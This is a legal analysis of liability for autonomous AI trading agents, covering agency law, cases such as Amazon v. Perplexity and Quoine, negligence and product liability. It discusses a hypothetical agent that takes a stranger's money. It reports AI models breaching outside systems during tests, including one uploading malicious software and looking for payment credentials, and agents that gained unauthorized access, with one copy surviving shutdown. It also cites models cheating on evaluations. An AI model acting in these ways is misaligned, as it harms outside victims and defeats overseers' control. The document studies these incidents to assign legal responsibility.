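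Now suppose the victim sends the developer proof of the theft and identifies the thief's wallet, and the thief returns to the website the next day. The developer knows more than Cox did. A household may share an internet connection, but a wallet that holds the proceeds of one theft is linked to a particular crime, even if nobody knows the thief's name. The developer could still say that the agent served this wallet automatically, like any other, and that doing nothing is not help. A court that followed *Risley* would look for a duty to act, which the developer might have if the law treated the website as a money transmitting business. Raising the wallet's transfer limit or helping the thief split up a payment would be the special treatment that was missing in *Taamneh*.

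The developer in version B, who only published the code and weights, resembles the gun manufacturers, because independent deployers stand between the developer and the thief, and the developer may have no way to learn who those deployers are. Any report of a particular theft would also arrive after the developer's only act of help. The same is true in version C, where the developer starts the agent and destroys the keys. Both developers could still be liable for what they did before release, if they had advertised the agent as a way to move stolen money or built it so that it was good for nothing else. An ordinary trading agent would not be good only for moving stolen money, because honest people also need to move money.

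### The agent that steals without a thief

In harm (ii), the agent takes a stranger's money without any user asking it to. The agent is not a legal person, so it can't commit a tort or a crime. Without a primary wrong, the developer has not aided one, however much the developer knew about the risk. Claims of contributory liability and inducement would face the same problem.

The developer also loses the best argument from *Risley*. Failla said the investors should pursue the people who had defrauded them, and she distinguished the platform from the "human intervention" that caused the harm. Here no human intervened between the release of the agent and the theft. In terms of the self-driving car analogy, the car robbed the bank without a human robber. The developer could therefore again be compared to a company whose cars have a dangerous flaw, which is the comparison Failla rejected.

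A person might still commit a wrong later. If a deployer in version B learns that the agent's wallet contains stolen money and spends it, the deployer has done something wrong, though the developer probably did not knowingly help. In version A, part of the stolen money may have reached the developer as fees. The stranger could then claim that part as unjust enrichment, which was not possible against Uniswap Labs because it had collected nothing. To recover the rest on the basis of the agent's act, the stranger would have to persuade a court to treat that act as some person's own. If that person were the developer, the developer would be directly liable, and the stranger would not need to prove that the developer had helped anyone.

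## Acting through software: whose act and whose intent

The law often treats one person's act as another's. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the driver's employer usually has to pay damages, even if it chose and trained the driver well. The stranger in harm (ii), whose money the trading agent took on its own initiative, would like to use this rule against the developer. But the rule covers people who work for others, and an AI agent is not a person.

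### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. American courts often take this definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Both sides must be persons, a term that includes companies and other bodies that can hold rights and obligations. The Restatement's commentary adds that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

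The requirement of consent leads to the same result. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that both sides must consent to an agency relationship, and that current language-model agents cannot do so.

An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrong without being at fault. A tool's owner is not automatically liable in this way. Someone who deliberately hits a neighbour with a hammer is liable, but if the hammer's head flies off and hits the neighbour, the neighbour normally has to prove carelessness or a defect. Calling an AI agent a tool may therefore make its acts the user's acts, but most claims still require proof of intention or carelessness.

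### Businesses that act through software

Contract law has dealt with this problem most fully. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a human reviewing what it does. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about their actions or the terms. The official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool, and it is not an agent in the legal sense despite its name. The comments say the intention needed to form a contract comes from the programming and use of the machine.

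The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but the program's action must be legally attributable to the person to be bound. In version A of the trading agent, that person is the developer, who launched the agent and runs its website. In version C, where the developer started the agent and destroyed the keys, the statutes leave open whether a deal made years later is still attributable to the developer. They make automated contracts valid, but they do not supply a party if the program's action is attributable to no one.

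In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline tried to disown what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt asked about bereavement discounts, and the chatbot gave the wrong answer, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including fees. He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or the chatbot, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

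The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and binds no other court. Rivers found that Air Canada itself had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He did not hold the airline vicariously liable for a wrong by the chatbot. Moffatt was a customer using the airline's website, so the airline's duty to him was easy to establish. A duty may be harder to establish for the stranger in harm (ii), who has never dealt with the developer.

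In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, the alleged agent was the software company itself. Derek Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and all of them turned him down. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent under federal discrimination law because they had delegated the rejection of candidates to it. The ruling tested only whether Mobley's allegations were legally sufficient, not whether they were true. It suggests that a software company can take on legal duties by performing a customer's function for it. That fits version A better than version B, where the developer only publishes code and weights.

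### Agents that log in for users: *Amazon v. Perplexity*

In 2026 a federal appeals court had to decide who visits a website when an AI agent does the browsing. The case concerned Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, which has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

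Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking. To win, it had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorization, obtained information, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, but the Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it considered the appeal.

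At the June hearing, the judges were unsure how to describe what had happened. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

On 4 August the court threw out Chesney's order. Judge Milan Smith reasoned that the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the tool's help. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) adds that the judges worried that Amazon's theory would expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Amazon's claim under California's broader computer-crime law also failed, because that law too applies only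 to a person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

Both the user and Perplexity had a part in operating the assistant, so calling it a tool does not by itself show whose tool it is. The answer depended heavily on Comet's design, because Comet runs on the user's machine. An agent that logged in from its developer's servers would be a harder case. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman predicts that courts will look more closely at what providers do to help their users, and that a provider who does enough will become the legally relevant actor.

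Smith limited the ruling to "access" on the record before the court and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court left the ruling in place despite Amazon's objections.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told Muse's users that unauthorized agents violate the conditions those users had accepted. Smith had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. That remedy works against people who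 have agreed to the terms, so it would not help someone whose only connection with an agent is that it took their money.

### A fixed program and its programmer's knowledge

The leading case on the state of mind behind an automated trade comes from Singapore. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which another company, B2C2, traded by computer program. In April 2017 an error by Quoine cut off the exchange's supply of outside prices, and most offers disappeared. Quoine's software then began closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, which meant buying ether with their bitcoin at whatever price was available. B2C2's program was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price, and the exchange completed the trades automatically.

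Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers were mistaken about the price. Under Singapore common law, a mistake by one side makes a contract void only if the other side knew about it. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place, so the courts had to decide whose knowledge counted.

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal asked whether the programmer, Maxime Boonen, had written the program knowing that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept its price of 10 bitcoin, and whether he had meant to exploit such a mistake. The majority was also willing to consider anything he learned between writing the program and the trade. Boonen had chosen that price as a fallback for times when the program lacked market data, not to take advantage of a mistake, so the contracts stood.

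The reasoning has three premises:

1. The program only follows its rules.
2. The programmer chose those rules and understood what they would do.
3. The programmer's purpose in choosing a rule is therefore the purpose behind any trade that the rule produces.

The majority correctly described B2C2's program as deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. But determinism matters less than it seems to, because an AI agent with frozen weights can also be deterministic if its developer turns off the random element in how it picks words. The second premise fails for a program that learns. Boonen chose the number 10 for B2C2's program, but nobody chose a rule telling the trading agent to take a stranger's money when its funds ran low. The developer would not find such a rule even by reading every weight.

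A court that applied the *Quoine* test to harm (ii) would therefore examine the developer's state of mind and find nothing about the theft, unless testing had already revealed the agent's tendency to steal. The agent's records might look more incriminating if they contained a sentence such as "this account belongs to someone else, but I need the funds". That sentence would show intent if a human employee had written it, but no rule treats the agent's reasoning as the developer's state of mind.

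In his dissent in *Quoine*, Judge Jonathan Mance asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades, and concluded that such a trader would have thought something had gone badly wrong. This test does not require anyone to have had a particular thought at a particular time, so it works better for a program whose choices nobody planned.

### Objective standards for agents without intentions

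Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin similarly argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should stop looking for intentions that AI programs do not have. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts, or judge the people who design and deploy it by whether they took reasonable care. Their strongest argument is that nobody should be held to a lower standard of care because they replaced a human worker with an AI. A human trader who took a stranger's money to cover a shortage would have committed a wrong, and the trader's employer might well have to pay.

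The presumption is easier to accept in civil cases, where making a developer repay stolen money spreads a loss, than in criminal ones, where imprisonment would punish someone who never decided to steal. It is also unclear what counts as reasonable behaviour for a system that can read thousands of contracts in a minute and still miss something obvious to a child. Presuming that the agent intended the theft does not determine who has to pay for it. Ayres and Balkin rely on a human who designed or deployed the program, so in version C the stranger could only criticize what the developer did before losing control.

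### Treating the deployer as principal

Courts could instead extend vicarious liability to whoever puts an AI agent to work. Gabison and Xian think this rule may suit agents better as they become more autonomous, because their work becomes more like a service than a product. They also describe two ways a principal can be directly liable. One is negligent selection, such as choosing an agent for a task without checking whether it is suitable. The other is negligent supervision, which could include failing to watch an agent that recruits other agents.

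The deployer may be the wrong person to make responsible. Gabison and Xian observe that users often cannot tell whether an agent is defective, and may be unable to change it even if they can tell. This supports holding the provider liable, since the provider can prevent accidents more cheaply. Providers answer that they cannot predict what every customer will do with an agent. The two sides could divide the risk by contract, but a stranger harmed by the agent would not be a party to that contract.

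Vicarious liability also brings back the question of intent, which this approach was supposed to avoid. Under the *Restatement*, an employee acts outside the job when pursuing an independent course of conduct that is not meant to serve the employer. In harm (ii), the agent took the money to fund its trading, which appears to serve the business. If it had instead bought computing power to keep itself running after the business closed, a court would have to ask what the agent meant to achieve.

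The hardest case is an agent with no deployer left. Agency depends on the principal's control, and a human agent's authority normally ends when the principal dies. If the same limits applied to AI, the developer in version C could stop being a principal by destroying the keys, and the law would reward people for launching agents they cannot stop. A court could avoid this by treating whoever launched the agent as its permanent principal. But that person would then be liable for everything the agent does over decades, without any power to intervene, which is a much heavier liability than an employer's.

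### Making the agent a legal entity

Another proposal is to give the agent a legal identity, as the law already does for companies. In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib start from the difficulty of identifying which AI caused a harm. An AI system can copy itself, split up or merge with others, and what looks like one agent may be several models working together. They distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI's act to a human, from "thick" identification, which picks out a single agent with stable goals. Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", an AI-run legal entity that could own property, make contracts and be sued. A victim could sue the A-corp without proving which copy of a model had acted.

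An A-corp can pay only what it owns, and the agent in harm (ii) stole because it was short of money. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. A developer might put a risky agent into an entity with almost no assets and keep the profits elsewhere. Requiring insurance or a minimum level of capital would reduce this problem. Utah and Idaho have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood, so A-corps also face political resistance.

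Someone would have to register the entity, too. The developer in version C has little reason to do so, and the agent has no legal standing to register itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that would tie every AI system to one or more identified legal persons and provide a way to revoke an agent's authority. Organizations could then refuse to deal with unregistered agents. That would make it harder for an ownerless agent to do business with banks and large companies, but the agent could still trade with anonymous wallets on a blockchain.

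Company law may already allow something similar. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how a person could form a limited liability company (LLC), require it in the operating agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. Many states dissolve an LLC after 90 days without a member, and scholars disagree about whether careful drafting can avoid this. If the arrangement worked, the developer in version C could leave behind a company for victims to sue, but it would probably have little money.

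### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has adopted a much narrower rule. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule does not decide whether an AI system can be an agent or a person.

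The law is less specific about what a plaintiff has to prove. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to establish every element of their claims. Amendments in September 2025 then specified that a defendant may raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may show that somebody else was partly at fault.

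These exceptions still let a developer argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which is very close to the forbidden argument that the agent acted by itself. According to one analysis by the California Legislature, the bill "seeks to foreclose" the claim that an AI "acted unforeseeably". That is hard to reconcile with the enacted text, which expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. A court would probably follow the text. If so, the ban would matter most where foreseeability is not an issue, or where a defendant wants to blame the AI as though it were another person at fault.

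It is also unclear how often defendants had used the forbidden defence. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers had attempted it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it, and its example of an attempt came from another country, where Air Canada had tried it in a case about its chatbot. According to the other legislative analysis, AI defendants had instead relied on free speech, Section 230 and the plaintiff's failure to prove negligence or strict liability.

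No court appears to have interpreted the new section yet. *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed on 16 November 2026, could test it. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses OpenAI of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, following several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face incident. But the section covers harm "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI could argue that a state suing over danger to the public was not itself harmed.

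### Who took the stranger's money

In harm (ii), the stranger's most direct claim would be conversion, the tort of taking control of someone else's property. Conversion does not require dishonesty. A person who sells a neighbour's bicycle, believing it is their own, has converted it. But the person must intend to deal with that particular property, and the developer never meant to deal with the stranger's account.

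In version A, a court could treat the agent as the developer's instrument and the transfer as the developer's act. The stranger would then argue that the developer intended the agent to move money and left it to choose which money. That argument has some force, because the developer chose to give the agent discretion. But it stretches the idea of intention a long way, and a court might prefer to ask whether the developer was careless in making that choice.

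The developer's absence in version C would not be a defence by itself. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the owners of an empty farmhouse in Iowa had rigged a shotgun to fire when anyone opened a bedroom door. It badly injured a trespasser, and the state's supreme court upheld damages against the owners, although they were not there and nobody controlled the gun. But they had set it up to shoot whoever came in, whereas the developer set up the agent to trade. If tests before launch had shown the agent emptying other people's accounts whenever it ran short, the developer's position would be much closer to that of the owners.

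The hacking law that Amazon used fits harm (ii) poorly. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the court treated the user who gave the assistant its task as the person accessing the site, but in versions A and C nobody told the agent to enter the stranger's account. The stranger could argue that the developer caused the access, but would still have to show that it was intentional.

In version B, the agent is the deployer's instrument, and the developer is like a toolmaker. California's ban still covers this developer because it applies to anyone who developed the AI, but the developer may present evidence that the deployer was at fault. In version C, there is no separate deployer to blame. The developer could not argue in defense that the agent acted alone, but the stranger would still need a claim that does not require anyone to have intended the theft.

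## Making and releasing: negligence, strict liability and defective products

The stranger whose money the agent took could sue for negligence, which requires carelessness but not intent, or under strict liability, which requires neither. Under both theories, a court would judge how the developer designed, tested and released the agent. A brake manufacturer no longer controls the brakes it sold years ago, but it may still have to pay if they fail. Likewise, a developer who destroys an agent's keys could still be liable, because the court would judge what the developer did before losing control of the agent.

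### The duty to take care

To win in negligence, the stranger must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a type of loss that the law compensates. People usually have no duty to protect strangers from harm by others. Courts find a duty much more readily when the defendant created the danger, for example by releasing an agent that can move money.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied negligence law to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother's suit over her 14-year-old son's suicide. Under Florida law, a duty arises "whenever a human endeavor creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", provided the defendant is in a position to control the risk. Judge Conway held that the mother had sufficiently alleged a duty, because the companies had created such a risk by releasing the chatbot to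 the public.

The control requirement is the best argument for the developer in version C, who started the agent and destroyed the keys before it took any money. Character Technologies was still running its app when the boy died, so Conway did not have to decide when a defendant must have control. But that developer controlled the risk until launch, and a court could treat that as enough.

Courts have disagreed about duties in cryptocurrency cases. *Going after blockchain coders* (Schwinger, 2023) contrasts *Sarcuni*, where the people behind bZx faced a negligence claim over poor security, with the earlier cases *Berk v. Coinbase* and *BMA v. HDR Global Trading*. In both earlier cases, the courts held that the exchanges owed their users no duties beyond their contracts. The stranger in harm (ii) is in a better position than those users, because the complaint is that the developer's own agent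 took the money, not that the developer failed to stop somebody else.

### Whether leaving out a shutdown mechanism was careless

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge came loose in New York Harbor and sank. The employee in charge had been ashore for 21 hours, and Judge Learned Hand held the barge's owner partly responsible for the loss. Hand reasoned that failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL.

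Suppose the trading agent has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million loss during its life. A shutdown mechanism would cost $50,000 and reduce that chance by 80%.

- Without the mechanism, the expected loss is 0.02 × $10 million = $200,000.
- With it, the chance falls to 0.4% and the expected loss to $40,000.
- The mechanism therefore saves $160,000 on average and costs $50,000.

Leaving out the mechanism was careless under Hand's test. The estimate of the original chance of the loss does not need to be precise, because the mechanism would be worth its cost at any chance above 0.625%.

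The developer could reply that a shutdown key is itself dangerous because a thief could steal it, as happened at bZx. If the key added a 1% chance that a thief would use it to take $10 million, that would add $100,000 to the burden, for a total of $150,000. The mechanism would then be barely worth having, and if the chance were above 1.1%, it would do more harm than good. This is a serious argument against a key that can rewrite the agent or move its funds, but a much weaker one against a key that can only stop the agent, because a thief could do little with it except interrupt trading.

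The stranger must also prove that the missing mechanism caused the loss. If it would have prevented 80% of such losses, it would probably have prevented this one. If it would have prevented only 40%, the developer would still be careless to omit it, because it would prevent $80,000 in losses at a cost of $50,000, but any particular victim would probably have lost the money anyway. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares this kind of problem to medical malpractice, where it may be uncertain whether better treatment would have helped the patient. Some American courts compensate patients for the lost chance of recovery, and they could do the same for victims of AI agents.

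### What developers could foresee by late 2026

A court judges carelessness by what a reasonable developer could have foreseen at the time. The general kind of harm must have been foreseeable, but the exact sequence of events need not have been. In 2024, a developer could fairly have argued that the risk of an agent breaking into a stranger's account by itself was speculative, but that argument became much harder to make in 2026.

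Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests. The company later found a fourth incident. The models had been given hacking exercises and told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. According to Anthropic, it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. This failed, but the model found a free email provider and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

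This is close to harm (ii). The model's task required a payment, so it went looking for money it had no right to use. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but concluded in September that the models had been reckless. In a simulated repeat of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

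The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is further evidence. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, trace it through 64 days of warnings:

- On 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet in ways it was not allowed to, but did not shut it down.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. About 1,200 agents had turned an internal tool into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, but staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
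- On 5 July, another alert showed that agents had gained administrator-level access to that tool. OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- From 10 to 13 July, 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face.
- OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July, and found one last copy running on 29 July.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that investigators should examine these management decisions instead of asking why the models behaved as they did. That approach suits negligence law, which judges people's conduct. It would also help the stranger in version C, though the evidence would be different. Ignoring an alert is not careless if the developer has no way to stop the agent, so the stranger would have to rely on the decision to launch an agent that nobody could stop.

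The developer could answer that Anthropic's models were running without their usual safeguards and following instructions to hack. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It also says its pre-release tests had given no sign of misalignment this severe, which might suggest that a small developer could not have known either. But the incidents and the weakness of the tests are now public. A developer who knows that an agent can pass its tests and still behave recklessly has more reason to keep a way to stop it.

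The Institute for Law & AI cites an earlier report in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. All this evidence is about powerful general models, so it would count for less against the developer of a simple agent that could only place trades. Developers can still make these arguments about foreseeability under California's ban on the autonomy defence.

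Courts have not yet decided such a case. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI is being sued over attacks by its agents and that Anthropic calls liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

### When a thief or a deployer intervenes

In harm (i), a thief tells the agent to move stolen money, and the developer would argue that the thief caused the loss. A deliberate crime by someone else often ends a careless person's responsibility, but not when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a hotel that gives a guest's room key to anyone who asks is still partly responsible if a burglar uses it.

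The stranger would therefore have to show that the developer should have guarded against thieves in particular. That would be easier if the agent accepted instructions to split up payments and hide their source than if it only made transfers. The stranger would also have to prove that the agent made the loss worse, because the thief already had the money.

In version B, where the developer only published the code and weights, the deployer intervenes too. A deployer might retrain the model, remove its spending limits or give it access to a bank account. The more the deployer changes, the harder it is to blame the loss on the developer's release. If the deployer runs the agent exactly as published and it steals, this defence is weak.

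### Losing money without injury or damage

Negligence law readily compensates people for injuries and damaged property, but much less readily for pure economic loss, which is financial loss without either. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a huge leak drove residents out of a neighbourhood near Los Angeles, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court refused to let the businesses recover their lost income in negligence. One reason for such rules is that a single accident can cause financial loss to an almost unlimited number of people.

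If the agent dumps a token on the market and the price collapses, everyone who holds the token loses money, but most of them would probably have no negligence claim. Taking cryptocurrency from one person's wallet is different, because cryptocurrency is property, the victim has lost a particular quantity of it, and the number of victims is limited. A court could still call the loss purely economic, because nothing was physically damaged. The victim has a good but not certain argument that the rule against recovering purely economic loss in negligence should not apply to a taking.

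### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues for applying this doctrine to advanced AI because it creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully mitigate. The argument is strongest for an agent that could shut down a hospital or a power station. It is weaker for the trading agent, because stolen money is not physical harm and AI agents are becoming common. The doctrine also applies to whoever carries on the activity, so it normally covers the blaster and not the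 manufacturer of the explosives, which helps the developer in version B.

Courts are also reluctant to impose strict liability where ordinary care would have prevented the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable for shipping it, because careful maintenance and handling could have prevented the leak. If a $50,000 mechanism removes most of the risk from the trading agent, a court might decide the case under negligence too.

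The two rules give developers different incentives. The table uses the same figures as before and assumes that courts assess every case correctly. Each amount is the developer's average cost, including the cost of the mechanism.

| Rule | Without the mechanism | With the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Strict liability | $200,000 | $90,000 |
| Strict liability, if the developer has only $1 million | $20,000 | $54,000 |

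Under either rule, a developer who can pay the full $10 million would install the mechanism. Strict liability also affects whether to release the agent at all. A developer who expects to earn $70,000 from the agent would make $20,000 after paying for the mechanism under negligence, but would lose $20,000 under strict liability. Supporters of strict liability would say the agent should not be released, since its expected harm exceeds what it earns after the cost of the mechanism. But this calculation leaves out benefits to other people. Herbosch sees such benefits as one of the few reasons to treat AI differently, and otherwise thinks existing tort law can deal with agents after some refinement.

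The last row shows that strict liability may not lead a developer with little money to include the mechanism, because someone who can lose at most $1 million saves money by leaving it out. Compulsory insurance could correct this, but not for an anonymous developer.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, raises the further objections that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies to compete with their own customers. The first objection seems well founded, because a developer who gives a model away would bear the risk from every copy while earning nothing from most of them.

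Political support for stricter rules has grown anyway. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that American senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability.

### Escaped animals

The law on wild animals is a closer comparison for an agent that its developer can no longer control. Someone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable if it injures a person, however strong the cage was. Under the traditional American rule, the keeper may remain liable after the tiger escapes, even though the keeper can no longer control it. Liability may end if an animal returns to the wild in a place where its species naturally lives, because the keeper has then added no unusual danger. The developer in version C is in a worse position than a keeper whose animal escaped by accident, because the developer released the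 agent deliberately.

For dogs and other domestic animals, the common law imposes strict liability only if the keeper knew, or had reason to know, that the particular animal was unusually dangerous. This rule suits AI agents better than the one for tigers and other wild animals, since some agents are harmless and others are not. An agent that had emptied other people's accounts during testing would be like a dog that had already bitten someone.

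Both rules apply to keepers. In version B, each deployer keeps a copy, and the developer is more like a breeder, who is not normally liable under either rule. Both rules also mainly concern physical injury, so a court would have to extend them to cover stolen cryptocurrency. No reported decision appears to have applied either to an AI agent.

### Whether software is a product

Product liability is the form of strict liability that plaintiffs have used most against AI companies. It covers defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. The *Restatement* defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption, and includes other things distributed and used in a similar way. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and information as products, so a reader cannot bring a product liability claim over a book's ideas.

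Software resembles both a product and a service, and courts have split on how to classify it. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida judge held that a ride-hailing app was a product. The plaintiff had been hit by a driver whom the app had allegedly distracted. In 2023, a California state judge called Facebook more like a service than a product. The same year, a federal judge in California let product liability claims proceed over particular features of social media platforms because those features resembled tangible goods.

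Conway followed this feature-by-feature approach in *Garcia*. She held that the chatbot app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages and programming the characters to imitate human mannerisms. Conversations may have harmed the boy, but Conway reasoned that they were possible only because of the app's design.

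Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reads *Garcia* as confirming that courts are extending this analysis from social media to stand-alone AI systems. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) also describes courts applying to AI the terms they developed in the social media cases. But *Garcia* was a preliminary ruling, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it. Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warned that such early victories might give plaintiffs false hope.

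Harm (ii) avoids the hardest issue in *Garcia* because the stranger is complaining about a transfer of money, not about anything the agent said. The stranger did not buy the agent, but Florida and many other states also protect foreseeable bystanders. It is harder to show that the developer distributed a product commercially. The developer in version A has a fair chance of meeting that description because customers pay to use the agent. A hobbyist in version B, who publishes weights for free, probably does not meet it. In version C the developer has not distributed the agent to anyone, so American product liability law fits badly and negligence is the more natural claim.

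### A missing shutdown or update channel as a design defect

To prove a design defect, a plaintiff in many states must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This test is similar to Hand's, so the calculation for the shutdown mechanism would be useful evidence. A law requiring a shutdown function would make the plaintiff's case even easier to prove.

A developer might argue that permanence is not a defect because customers wanted it. An open-top car gives less protection in a crash, but it is not defective for that reason, because buyers want a car without a roof. This is a reasonable answer to a customer who chose an agent that nobody could tamper with, but a poor one to a stranger who never made that choice.

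An update channel is harder to defend as the safer alternative than a shutdown mechanism. It lets the developer repair a flaw, but it also lets anyone who steals the key give the agent new goals. A court would have a stronger basis for finding a defect if it compared the agent with one that had a key that could only shut it down.

For open-weight models, there may be no alternative design. The developer can include a shutdown function, but anyone running a copy can delete it. A stranger suing over the design would in effect be arguing that the developer should not have published the model, and courts seldom hold that a whole category of product should not exist.

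The stranger could also allege a manufacturing defect, for which a seller is liable even if it took every possible care. The usual example is one bad bottle in a batch of good ones, which does not suit software because every copy of a model is identical. Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The stranger would then not need to propose a better design, but would still have to show what was wrong with the data and that it led to the theft.

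### Warnings and recalls after release

Some duties can arise after a product is sold. Under the *Restatement*, a seller may have to warn people about a danger discovered later if four conditions are met:

- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk;
- the seller can identify the people who need the warning, and they probably don't know about the risk;
- a warning can reach them and they can act on it;
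- the risk is serious enough to justify the trouble of warning them.

Not every state recognizes this duty, and fewer recognize a duty to recall a product. Under the *Restatement*, a seller has a duty to recall only if a law or regulator requires the recall, or if the seller starts a recall voluntarily and carries it out carelessly.

A developer who destroys the keys can no longer recall the agent but can still issue a warning. The developer in version B could post a notice where people download the weights, even without knowing who has downloaded them. The developer in version C could publish the agent's wallet address and ask exchanges to refuse its money. A warning would help the agent's potential victims less, since they may not be able to protect themselves. In *Garcia*, Conway noted that a failure-to-warn claim requires that the failure caused the injury, and a stranger would struggle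 to show that a notice on a website would have saved the money.

### *Tulip Trading* and the duty to change code

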